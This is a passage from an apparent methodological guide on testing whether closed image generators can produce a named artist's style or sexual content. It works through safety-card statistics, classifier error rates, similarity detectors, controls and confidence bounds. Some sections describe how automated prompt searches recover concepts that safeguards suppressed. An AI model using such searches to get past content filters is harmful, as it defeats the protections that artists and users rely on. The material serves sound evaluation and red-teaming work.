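| Automated, 927 cases | The same, plus chat refusals | 99.2% | 85.9% |

Chat refusals made little difference to safety here. If every case counts towards the first score, they prevented about three more violations in the human-curated set and about two in the automated set. They also increased unnecessary refusals, from 8.8% to 11.6% in the human-curated set and from 12.5% to 14.1% in the automated set. So the chat model may account for many of the refusals a tester sees while preventing few violations that the other filters would have missed.

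OpenAI didn't publish a result with prompt and output blocking switched off, so the comparison can't show that the ability to draw erotic images was removed from the generator. A score of 97.1% could come from a generator that rarely draws them or from one that often draws them but has good filters.

The choice of prompts also affects the score. Across all policy areas and with every safeguard active, the service avoided violations in 97.1% of cases from human testers but only 93.2% of cases based on real-world use, even though the testers' prompts were adversarial. A tester therefore shouldn't treat the score from one prompt set as a rate for the whole service.

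### Two modes that look equally safe

For Images 2.0, OpenAI published results from before and after filtering. It used prompts written to elicit violations in every policy category it tracks, including sexual content and violence. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke policy. OpenAI then worked out whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught the violating images. This scored both checks on the same images, including those a live service would have blocked before generation.

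| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
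| Of those, caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| All images that were harmless or caught | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Before filtering, standard mode produced violations more than three times as often as thinking mode. The final row shows almost no difference after filtering. Of all the images generated, 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode would have broken policy and got past both checks. An outsider who counted only those images would not detect the difference before filtering.

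The final rates match because two differences cancel out. Thinking mode produced about a third as many violations per image, but the checks missed about three times as large a share of them (12.5% against 3.9%). OpenAI says thinking mode produced fewer violations because it transforms harmful requests, but doesn't explain why the checks missed a larger share. The transformation may remove the most obvious violations and leave subtler ones that are harder to catch.

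OpenAI presents standard mode and thinking mode as two modes of the same image model, so even the rate before filtering depends on both the generator and the system that prepares its prompts. Thinking mode's 6.7% doesn't mean that the generator lost the ability to make the other images. Standard mode's 22.0% isn't an upper limit on what the generator can do either, because it comes from one set of prompts and combines every policy category.

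The two checks also overlap heavily. In standard mode, 469 of the 685 violating images would have triggered both. The prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, or 69%, compared with 78% of those the image check caught. Images that got past one check were therefore somewhat more likely to get past the other. Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted about 20 undetected images, but there were 27.

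An outsider who carefully counted blocks might notice more of them in standard mode, where the violating images that the checks caught make up 21.1% of all images, than in thinking mode, where they make up 5.8%. But the outsider couldn't work out the number of violations from the number of blocks, because OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless images the checks would also have blocked, and a live prompt check stops some requests before anyone can see the images they would have produced.

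The first thinking-mode run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The 6,944 images therefore include repeated attempts at the same requests and carry less information than images from 6,944 separate prompts would.

Later cards show how much such figures depend on the test. The Images 2.5 card uses Images 2.0 as a baseline and reports that 1.64% of the older model's results were violations that got through, nearly twice the rate in the Images 2.0 card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The corresponding figures for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, were 1.09% and 1.41%. For Images 2.6, Arab48 reports 1.72% and 2.14% on 3,077 difficult prompts, with no statistically significant overall change from version 2.5.

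The Images 2.5 card also reports sexual content separately from other categories. With Sunburst, 89.1% of the sexual prompts ended in a block, 10.4% in a safe image and 0.52% in a violating image that got through. For hateful content, 11.9% ended in a block and 87.7% in a safe image. A tester can therefore expect mostly blocks for sexual content and mostly substitute images for hateful content. The rates for violating images rest on very few cases. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of sexual prompts, but its percentages fit a set of 193, in which a single violating image would account for the 0.52%.

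"Blocked" in that card includes blocks both before and after generation, so the figure could be 89.1% whether the generator drew a sexual image for nearly every prompt or never received most of them.

### Reading a refusal, a substitute and a block

A refusal is evidence that the product refuses that request from that account. It doesn't show that the request broke a rule, because the 4o service also refused some permitted requests. It is evidence about the generator only if the tester knows that the generator ran.

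When a service returns a harmless substitute, the generator may have been unable to draw what the user asked for, or the service may have rewritten the prompt or steered the generator. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation of several models, compared two closed generators on a set of unsafe requests and found a safe rate of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It attributes many of Nano Banana Pro's safer pictures to modified prompts, whereas Seedream tended either to block a request or to let a harmful picture through.

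If the service returns a rewritten prompt that still names Olvane, a substitute picture of an ordinary harbour would suggest that her name didn't produce her style on that attempt, provided that the service hadn't steered the picture. That would be evidence of suppression, but it wouldn't establish removal.

A block after generation is the best sign of the three that the generator can make a forbidden picture, but its value depends on how often the classifier makes mistakes. The DALL·E 3 classifier flags 88.1% of racy images and 10.4% of harmless ones. If a test produces 1,000 images and 20 are racy, it flags about 18 of those and about 102 of the harmless ones, so only 15% of the blocked images are racy. If 500 are racy, 89% of the blocked images are. Frequent output blocks on explicit requests are therefore good evidence that the generator produces sexual images, provided that similar but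 harmless requests are rarely blocked. A few blocks on mild requests are not good evidence, because most of them may be classifier errors.

An output block is weaker evidence about Olvane's style than about sexual content. OpenAI describes output classifiers that detect policy violations such as sexual content, but it has published no test of one that recognises a painter's style. If the service blocked a finished picture of a harbour, the reason might be a bather on the quay rather than the style. If the service never blocked an output, the generator could still have imitated Olvane perfectly because no classifier was checking for the style, but the tester should then find the imitation among the returned pictures.

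## Choosing the requests and deciding what counts as the concept

The tester first has to decide how to ask for the concept and what a picture must show to count as containing it. Either decision can change the result even if the service stays the same. A tester who asks for Olvane only by name, and counts only pictures that her dealer would mistake for hers, will find far fewer imitations than one who uploads one of her paintings and counts any picture of a harbour with flat orange water.

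### Asking by name, by description or with a picture

A request by name, such as "a ferry terminal in the style of Marit Olvane", tests whether the generator links her name to her pictures. This kind of request most closely matches OpenAI's promise about living artists.

A request by description leaves out Olvane's name and asks for flat bands of grey and orange, with figures too tall for their boats. This can elicit her style even if the service blocks her name. But the description supplies part of the style, so, as with Spiderman, a generator could combine these features without having learned from her work. Each detail the tester adds makes an imitation more likely, but also makes it weaker evidence that the generator had learned Olvane's style.

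A tester can also upload one of her paintings as a reference image and ask for a new picture like it. The upload supplies even more of the style than a description does, so this mainly tests whether the generator can copy a style from a picture and whether the service allows it.

The tester should count each route separately. If a service returns imitations for none of 100 requests that name the artist, 20 of 100 that describe the style and 70 of 100 that include an upload, the pooled rate is 30%, which doesn't match the rate for any single route.

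### Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion 2.0

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, the phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", which names a fantasy and game artist, no longer had its usual effect. Many users assumed from this that the company had deleted his style from the model. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported complaints that the new version could no longer imitate specific artists. One user wrote, "What did you do to Greg." Artnet News also described version 2.0 as stopping users from making pictures in certain artists' styles.

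Stability AI had announced no such restriction. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a filter that removed adult content from the training data and a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, but doesn't mention artists. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that artists had not been filtered out and that the change came from how the tool encodes data. OpenCLIP, which came from LAION, a group that compiles open image collections, had replaced OpenAI's CLIP. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote, as quoted by The Decoder.

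His explanation fits how the model works. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes the encoder as fixed, so training the generator did not change how the encoder represented names. If Rutkowski's name had rarely appeared beside his pictures in the encoder's training data, its encoding would contain little information about his style. But outsiders couldn't check Mostaque's comparison, because OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data.

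Besides replacing the encoder in version 2.0, Stability AI trained the generator from scratch on newly filtered images, according to the model card. The filters removed explicit material and images of low aesthetic quality.

A December update helps to separate these causes. Version 2.1 kept OpenCLIP, but Stability AI loosened the adult filter and trained the model further. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) claims that version 2.1 was much better at various art styles and that many old prompts worked again. This suggests that the encoder did not cause every loss. But O'Connor's *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2* (2022) compared requests for Rutkowski's style on versions 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 with identical settings, and version 2.1 still fell short of 1.5.

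One would expect that result if the encoder caused most of the loss of Rutkowski's style. The evidence is thin because O'Connor compared a few images by eye and called his experiments neither rigorous nor exhaustive. To measure how much the encoder contributed, someone would have to train two generators on the same pictures with different encoders, and neither Stability AI nor O'Connor reports such a comparison.

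Some users who complained may also have missed the general quality of the images more than Rutkowski's particular style, since his name had become a shorthand for high-quality fantasy art, as PetaPixel and Willison (2022) both noted. Users also didn't know how much of his style remained in the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* claimed that his works were still in the data but that the encoder could no longer connect them with his name. If so, his style had been suppressed. Mostaque suggested fine-tuning the artists back in, which could work whether or not the generator had kept the style.

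Newer open generators can mislead a tester in the same way. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* that artists' names often had little or no effect on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even in short prompts. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that describing the styles might still produce them. A tester who tried only Olvane's name on one of these models could mistake its weak response to artists' names in general for a measure aimed at her.

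### Scoring style with an embedding

A similarity score is the style detector that takes the fewest resources to use. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a widely used one called the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). A network turns each picture into an embedding. Training pulls together the embeddings of pictures that share a style label, such as an artist's name, and pushes the others apart. The score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

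A tester could compare each returned picture with twenty real Olvanes, average the scores and count every picture above 0.5 as an imitation. But a fixed cutoff assumes that an artist's works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, proposes a way to check this. For an artist $k$, let $w_k$ be the median cosine between pairs of her own works. Then take the median cosine between her works and those of each other artist, and let $c_k$ be the highest of these medians. The discrimination gap is

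$$g_k = w_k - c_k$$

If the gap is negative, her works typically score closer to some other artist's than to each other.

Frochte calculated the gap for 91 artists, using 1,799 works. It was negative for 23 artists and reached 0.15, his threshold for clean separation, for only ten. Works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan had a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to those of Ivan Shishkin, who painted in the same tradition. A generated imitation of Shishkin could therefore score higher as a Levitan than a real Levitan would. Many of the individual results are uncertain because there were only about twenty works per artist. When Frochte resampled the works, just two of the 23 negative gaps stayed clearly negative. CLIP and two other general-purpose networks were also poor at separating artists from a shared tradition.

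Averaging over all of an artist's works, as a tester would, reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. A correction that lowers the scores of pictures close to many others reduced it to four. Olvane's obvious rivals are her former pupils, so the tester should calculate her gap against their paintings before scoring any generated picture.

Part of the difficulty is that one artist can work in several styles. *MegaStyle* (2026) rejects WikiArt, a collection sorted by artist, as a benchmark for style encoders because works by the same artist can differ so much. If Olvane had spent her twenties making dark etchings, the tester would have to leave them out of the reference set or score them separately.

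Older measures can do worse. *StyleJudge* (Lokesh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with 728 human ratings of pictures converted into broad styles, such as impressionism and mosaic. The correlation was 0.168 for CLIP similarity, 0.041 for a measure of texture statistics, and −0.404 for LPIPS, which was scored so that pictures closer to their unstyled source did better. The paper's own evaluator, which first receives two examples of the style, reached only 0.291. The human ratings are also a weak standard, because they came from three project team members with no art training, and only one person rated each pair.

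### Classifiers that identify the prompted artist

Another kind of detector predicts which artist's name was in the prompt. To test such classifiers, Su and colleagues built a set of 1.95 million images covering 110 artists by inserting different names into the same prompts. No method exceeded 91% accuracy in any of their single-artist tests, and long prompts were harder because the name had less influence on the picture. They also tested whether a classifier could tell if the prompt had named any artist. One built on CSD was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.2% for long ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

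These classifiers didn't carry over well to new generators. Accuracy on a generator's images improved only when the training set included images from that generator. This is a serious obstacle with a closed service, because the tester would need labelled pictures it had made in response to Olvane's name, which it won't produce. A classifier trained on an open generator's imitations of Olvane might not recognise the closed generator's version.

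A correct prediction doesn't prove resemblance either, because the classifier may be detecting a feature that one generator adds in response to Olvane's name, such as a particular sky that Olvane never painted. When the request used a description instead of a name, the classifier has no name to recover.

### Asking the artists

An artist can judge resemblance directly. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) invited twelve contemporary artists from Romania, Bulgaria, France, Austria and the United Kingdom to contribute three works each. They gave ChatGPT the 36 works as reference images and used the same instruction each time to ask for a new work in the artist's spirit, technique and style, with a different composition and concept, in which the artist should still be recognisable. ChatGPT made two pastiches of each work, 72 in all. Dinu, Mihail and colleagues repeated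 the procedure with Google's Gemini in *Back to Back with a Copy* (2026).

Both studies used five networks to measure the distance between each original and its pastiches. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Network | What it mainly captures, according to the studies | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN-Style | Texture and colour | 0.063 | 0.064 |
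| CLIP | Subject and concept | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| ResNet50-Style | Artistic style | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| DINOv2 | Fine detail and composition | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| VGG19 | Overall perceptual features | 0.674 | 0.699 |

The artists also rated how much they recognised their own artistic language in the pastiches, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The mean was 3.58 for ChatGPT and 4.99 for Gemini, with wide variation between artists.

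Which service came closer depended on which of the five measures was used. Gemini was about 15% closer by CLIP, slightly closer by ResNet50 and DINOv2, and slightly further away by the other two. The rankings of individual pictures also differed. Across the Gemini pastiches, the correlation between two measures averaged about 0.37, and between AdaIN and CLIP it was only 0.03.

None of the five can replace the artists as judges. In the ChatGPT study, Dinu and colleagues converted the artists' mean grade into a distance of 0.642 and noted that it closely matched VGG19's 0.648 for the first set of pastiches. The two no longer matched in the second study, where the same conversion gives 0.501 for Gemini and VGG19's average distance rose to 0.699.

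They also interpret the small AdaIN distances as success with texture, and the large DINOv2 and VGG19 distances as failure with composition. But each network has its own scale, and neither study reports how far apart two works by the same artist, or by unrelated artists, would be. Without those figures, we can't tell whether 0.063 is close or 0.463 is far. The instruction also required a different composition, so a large DINOv2 or VGG19 distance could mean that the generator followed it.

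The artists' grades have limits too. The artists knew the pictures were AI-made, and they had graded ChatGPT's pastiches before they saw Gemini's. The studies included no genuine works or human imitations for comparison. Some comments were about quality or meaning as much as resemblance. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up his drawings by erasing and reapplying marks, wanted "more hand, more touch". Olvane might likewise reject a picture as lifeless when a buyer would take it for hers. The tester has to decide whether the claim is about the artist's judgement or the buyer's. If it is about the buyer's, a panel of dealers may be better judges than the artist.

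The uploads supplied the colours, textures and shapes, so the pastiches don't show that either generator had learned these artists' styles in training. Philip Patkowitsch, one of the twelve, thought that Gemini had used parts of his original image, which a generator could do without having trained on his work. An imitation made from an upload therefore doesn't contradict a training-data claim, but it would contradict a refusal claim that covers uploads or a removal claim that covers every input.

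To find out whether training contributed anything, the tester could also upload unpublished paintings by an unknown artist. If the generator copies those as closely as it copies Olvane's, the upload is enough to explain the result. A style that appears in the output without being supplied is better evidence that the generator learned it in training. Dinu and colleagues observed that Gemini often did not follow the instruction and instead used the styles of famous works, such as those of Egon Schiele and Grant Wood, neither of whom was among the twelve artists.

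### Nudity, suggestiveness and explicit acts

For sexual content, the tester needs separate definitions of nudity, suggestiveness and explicit acts. Nudity depends on which parts of the body are visible. A picture of a life-drawing class would count only as nudity. Suggestiveness depends on pose, expression and setting, and a picture can be suggestive even when everyone in it is dressed. Whether a picture shows an explicit act depends on what people are doing, even if most of their skin is covered. NudeNet, an open detector that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) cites, checks for exposed body parts, so it could flag the drawing class and miss a couple having sex under a blanket.

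Most detectors give each picture a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a picture counts as showing the concept. If 6 of 200 pictures score above 0.9, 22 above 0.5 and 60 above 0.1, the tester could report a rate of 3%, 11% or 30% from the same pictures.

Stable Diffusion 2 shows how much a detector's threshold matters, although its detector filtered training data rather than test results. For version 2.0, Stability AI set the filter's threshold at an estimated 0.1 probability that an image was unsafe. The company later acknowledged that this had drastically reduced the number of people in the data and made it harder to generate them. For version 2.1, the threshold was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Stability AI described both versions as filtered for adult content, so that description of training data is not very informative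 without the threshold.

Even the strict filter may have done less than reports suggested. Artnet News wrote that the filter had removed the ability to create explicit images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* compared version 2 with version 1.4 on prompts that tend to produce several kinds of inappropriate images. Steering version 1.4 away from such images during generation worked better than version 2's data filtering alone, and combining the two worked best. The comparison covers more than sexual content, so it doesn't show how many explicit images the filter left.

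A detector can also miss the same pictures as the service's own filter. OpenAI built DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images on CLIP, and *stable diffusion safety checker*, a model card by Ozoani, describes a checker that also uses CLIP. A CLIP-based detector might miss sexual pictures that a CLIP-based filter had already let through. People should therefore label a random sample of the pictures, including some that the detector didn't flag. The requests should ask only for invented adults, because the law restricts testing for child abuse imagery, as a later section explains.

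### Controls

Finding no pictures in Olvane's style means little unless the same test can find styles that the service permits. The tester should send each request again with the name of a long-dead harbour painter, with an invented name and with no name. If the dead painter's name changes the picture and Olvane's doesn't, the generator's failure to imitate her is not a general weakness with names. The dead painter should be about as well known as she is, since a generator may imitate Turner because it has seen so many of his paintings. For sexual content, the tester should send similar requests that the rules allow, such as swimmers on a beach, to measure how often the service blocks harmless pictures.

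Su and colleagues used the no-name control on open generators, keeping the rest of the prompt and the random starting point the same. For the open generator SDXL, the average CLIP similarity between pictures with and without an artist's name was 0.571 for short prompts and 0.738 for long ones, so a name made less difference in a long prompt. If a closed service doesn't let the tester fix the starting point, the tester needs several pictures from each version of the request to separate the effect of the name from ordinary variation.

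The tester should also run the requests and the detector on an open generator known to produce the concept. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would work for Rutkowski's style. For Olvane's, the tester could fine-tune an open model on her paintings with her permission. If the test doesn't find her style in that model's pictures, then not finding it in the closed service's pictures is no evidence that the service can't produce it.

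Human graders shouldn't know where a picture came from. The tester can mix the service's pictures with the controls, some little-known Olvanes and paintings by her pupils, then remove file names, signatures and watermarks. The pupils' paintings provide a baseline. If dealers attribute 20% of them to Olvane and also attribute 20% of the generated pictures to her, this suggests only that the generator imitates her about as well as her pupils do.

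Each request should run in a fresh session with any memory feature switched off. In the ChatGPT study, one pastiche of a Patkowitsch work contained a version of a painting by Ion Grigorescu, another of the twelve artists. Dinu and colleagues don't establish why, but an earlier upload may have carried over. In a test of Olvane's name, a carried-over upload could cause an imitation that the name alone would not.

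Finally, the tester should check the detector on labelled pictures before using it on the service's output. These should include generated pictures as well as real paintings, because Su and colleagues found that learning to recognise a style from original artworks doesn't fully capture how generators render it. The tester can use one set to choose the threshold, which should be fixed before seeing any of the service's pictures, and a second set to measure how often the detector misses the concept or reports it when it's absent. The tester needs both error rates to correct the final count.

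## Calculating what a run of clean images proves

Suppose a tester sends 500 requests for a harbour in Olvane's style and the detector finds that style in none of the results. This is much weaker evidence than a single picture truly in her style, which would refute the claim that the service cannot produce one. No finite number of clean pictures can prove that claim, because the next request could produce an exception.

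A picture is authentic if the named version of the service returned it for the recorded request, no upload supplied the style, and a person has confirmed what it shows. The tester should therefore keep the full request, the response and the original file. One authentic picture disproves only a claim that the generator "cannot" or "never" produces such content. If the developer promised that fewer than one request in 100 would produce blocked content, one such picture in 500 requests is compatible with the promise.

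A run of clean images can put an upper limit on how often the concept appears. That limit applies to the whole service rather than to the model alone, because the service's filters may be the reason the images are clean.

### The bound after zero hits

Let $p$ be the chance that one request returns an image with the concept. The chance of a clean result is then $1-p$, and the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$, provided that the results are independent and $p$ stays the same. The 95% upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

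$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small rates $\ln(1-p_U)$ is close to $-p_U$, which leaves an approximation that a tester can work out in their head:

$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean images | 95% upper bound | Images with the concept per million requests, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
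| 500 | 0.60% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A bound ten times lower needs ten times as many images, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean ones. If one of those 300,000 contained the concept, the claim that the generator cannot produce it would be false, and the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 in 100,000.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above $p_U$, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below $p_U$, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew about the service beforehand. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the approximation becomes 4.6.

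### DALL·E 3's 500 public-figure prompts

OpenAI obtained a clean result of this kind when it tested whether DALL·E 3 would depict public figures. It used GPT-4 to write 500 prompts requesting them and ran the prompts with DALL·E 3's safeguards switched on. A classifier detected faces in the images, GPT-4 identified the faces, and people reviewed the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

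If each prompt counts as one independent image, the true rate could still be 0.6%, or 6,000 images per million such requests. But the result is strong evidence of improvement, because if the launch version had kept the early version's rate of 2.5%, the chance of 500 clean images would have been about 3 in a million.

The figure of 500 is an assumption, though, because OpenAI doesn't state how many images it counted. The total was probably some other number, since 2.5% of 500 would be 12.5 images. OpenAI also ran 500 prompts from its early users. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these, and the image-generation component refused another 29.0%. If they refused the synthetic prompts at the same rates, only 186 of the assumed 500 returned a picture. The bound per request would still be 0.6%, because a refused request is a clean result, but the bound per returned picture would be 1.6%. The tester has to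 decide whether the claim is about requests or returned pictures.

OpenAI had chosen the early users' prompts because they were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% of them still did so at launch. Those few pictures refute any claim that the launch version couldn't depict a public figure, despite the clean result on the synthetic prompts. The 0.7% rate doesn't contradict the 0.6% bound, because the bound covers only prompts like the ones GPT-4 wrote. With only three or four pictures of public figures, it is also hard to say how much the rates for the two sets differ.

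### Several images from each prompt

Suppose the tester requests four pictures for each of 500 Olvane prompts, and all 2,000 are clean. Treating them as independent gives a bound of 0.15%. But if a prompt's wording leads the service to remove her name, the service will probably do so all four times, so the last three pictures add little information.

The usual correction divides the number of images by the design effect:

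$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per prompt, and the correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. With $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 2.5, so the 2,000 images provide as much evidence as 800 independent ones and the bound rises to 0.37%. With $\rho = 1$, they provide as much evidence as 500, and the bound is 0.6%.

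The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean test, because every result is the same. A pilot with a style that the service permits could provide an estimate, although a forbidden style may behave differently. It is safer to assume $\rho = 1$ and count prompts rather than images. OpenAI lets developers request several images from a single prompt, but one image from each of 2,000 prompts gives a firmer bound than 2,000 images from fewer prompts, for about the same money.

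This problem also affects published bounds. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) calculates upper limits on how often open models produce concepts that developers have tried to erase. It uses about 12,270 images per concept, but from only 600 prompts, each shifted slightly in embedding space about 20 times. Its formula assumes independent samples and allows a margin of 1.5 percentage points for chance. If $\rho$ were only 0.1, the images would be equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones, and the margin would have to be 2.6 points.

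Hoeffding's inequality works for any true rate of prohibited images but is very loose when that rate is near zero. For 500 clean images, it gives an upper bound of 5.5% at 95% confidence, while the exact calculation gives 0.6%. A tester who finds only clean images should use the exact calculation.

### Missed cases and false alarms

If the detector misses a fifth of the pictures that show the concept, a clean run is easier to get. The chance of a detected hit falls from $p$ to $0.8p$, so the bound becomes

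$$p_U \approx \frac{3}{0.8\,n} = \frac{3.75}{n}$$

The bound rises from 0.37% to 0.47% for the 2,000 Olvane pictures, which count as 800 independent images after the correction for clustering. For 500 independent images it rises from 0.6% to 0.75%. Reaching a bound of 1 in 100,000 now takes 375,000 clean images.

The miss rate is also an estimate. For example, the 78.1% detection rate of OpenAI's racy-image classifier comes from only 64 images, and a classifier that catches only about 68% would do at least that well 5% of the time. Using 68% gives a bound of 0.88% for 500 independent images. This result combines two 95% confidence bounds, so the tester can claim only 90% confidence in it.

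OpenAI hasn't published a miss rate for the faces in its public-figure test, and another of its results gives some reason to want one. When users tried the early version, just under 2.6% of the images contained public figures. The share was almost the same, 2.5%, when prompts asked for public figures outright. The early safeguards may already have stopped most direct requests, or the labelling may have missed many of the faces. If it did miss many, the clean result at launch is weaker evidence.

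Running a second detector can expose misses. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) edited an open model to suppress nudity and generated 1,500 new images. The detector NudeNet flagged none of them, and Zhu reports an upper bound of 0.25% on the rate of flagged images. (The one-sided formula above would give 0.2%, but Zhu uses a slightly wider two-sided interval.) A second detector flagged 0.13%, which would be two images. Someone would have to look at them to tell whether NudeNet missed nudity or the second detector raised false alarms.

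Detectors can disagree by much more than that. In one of Zhu's comparisons, NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18% of the images, depending on the version of the model, while a CLIP-based detector flagged 29% to 99%. Both detectors ranked the versions in the same order, so either could support a claim that one version is safer than another. But a larger sample wouldn't help a tester who needs the actual rate.

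False alarms cause the opposite problem, and they matter most when the concept is rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 imitates Olvane, and the detector catches 80% of imitations and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. Among 3,000 pictures, about three would be imitations. The detector would flag two or three of them, along with about 30 ordinary harbours.

If $f$ is the share of pictures flagged, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $s$ the share of real cases caught, the corrected estimate is

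$$\hat p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

This works well for common concepts. Here, though, $f$ varies by chance by about 0.19 percentage points between tests, almost twice the true rate of 0.1%, so the estimate could easily be zero or negative. It is better to have people check the 32 or so flagged pictures, which takes a few minutes, and count only the ones they confirm.

Human review corrects a detector's false alarms but not its misses. In OpenAI's test, reviewers would never have seen a face that the first classifier overlooked. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about 30 of 3,000 clean pictures, so if it flags none, the tester should check that it is working.

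### A service that changes during the test

The formula also assumes that the service doesn't change during the test. If OpenAI replaced the model or adjusted a filter halfway through the Olvane test, only half the pictures would be evidence about the current version, and the bound for that version would double from 0.47% to 0.94%. The original bound was 0.15%, which assumed that all 2,000 pictures were independent and the detector was perfect.

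Since OpenAI now launches new image models every few months, the tester should choose a fixed version. Developers can lock in a dated version, called a snapshot, to keep the model's behaviour consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* page. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists a snapshot dated 8 September 2026. This promise of consistency covers only the model, so OpenAI could still change the filters around it.

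The tester can detect such a change by repeating a fixed set of control requests every day. If their refusal rate jumps from 10% to 40% on the fourth day, the pictures from before and after the jump belong in separate counts.

### Random sampling and deliberate search

Every bound so far covers only prompts like the ones the tester sampled, because the rate depends heavily on the prompts. A tester could lower the bound for any service by adding harmless prompts to the test. *InGuard* (2026) ran risky and harmless prompts through five open generators and had another model label the images. That model flagged between 21.6% and 94% of the images from risky prompts, depending on the generator and the kind of risk, but never more than 3.2% for any group of harmless prompts. Even two sets of pornographic prompts gave different rates on the same generator, 30.5% and 52.8%.

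For this reason, the tester should write down which requests the claim covers and then draw from them at random. For Olvane, the tester could combine her name with a long list of subjects, phrasings and languages. The bound would then apply only to those combinations, not to requests that describe her style without naming her.

A good random sample can still miss a serious weakness. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 on the list always produces an Olvane and the rest never do. The chance that 3,000 random prompts include at least one that works is

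$$1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 26\%$$

The other 74% of the time, the tester gets a clean run and correctly reports a rate of at most 0.1%, since the true rate is 0.01%. But anyone who has a working prompt gets an Olvane on every attempt and can post the prompt online for others to use. The tester would need about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of finding a working one.

A determined user adapts each prompt to the last result and starts from what has worked for other people, rather than choosing prompts at random. To measure how much persistence matters, Mansi and colleagues ran automated searches for prompts that brought back sexual content in three open models, each of which suppressed it by a different method. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for all three, so a tester who stopped there would have reported them all clean. With 10,000 queries, it averaged 8%, 60% and 65%,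 and it was still rising. These figures don't transfer directly to a closed service, because at least one of the search methods needs the model's weights.

A search can succeed more often than even a carefully calculated upper limit. Mansi and colleagues compared their upper limits, calculated at 99% confidence, with the success rates of existing searches in 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept. In four combinations, a search exceeded the limit. For one method of erasing artists' styles, the limit was 42.7% and the best search reached 50.2%. They attribute such cases to barely coherent prompts outside the region they had sampled.

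The tester should also search for prompts that produce the artist's style or sexual content, since one hit, however it was found, disproves the claim that the generator cannot produce them. A failed search puts no upper bound on how often the generator produces such images, because its prompts aren't a random sample. The tester therefore needs to keep search results out of the count for the random sample.

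Hits from an automated search also need extra careful review, because a search that rewards high detector scores tends to find the detector's mistakes. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) looked for images that lacked a requested object, and at first most of the apparent failures it found were classifier errors. After it switched to a combination of classifiers, human reviewers attributed over 80% of the failures to the generator.

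### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Some researchers try to predict rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a prompt which fails today may succeed once in 1,000 attempts. For each test prompt they estimate this chance, the elicitation probability $p$, and convert it into a score:

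$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises as $p$ rises. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

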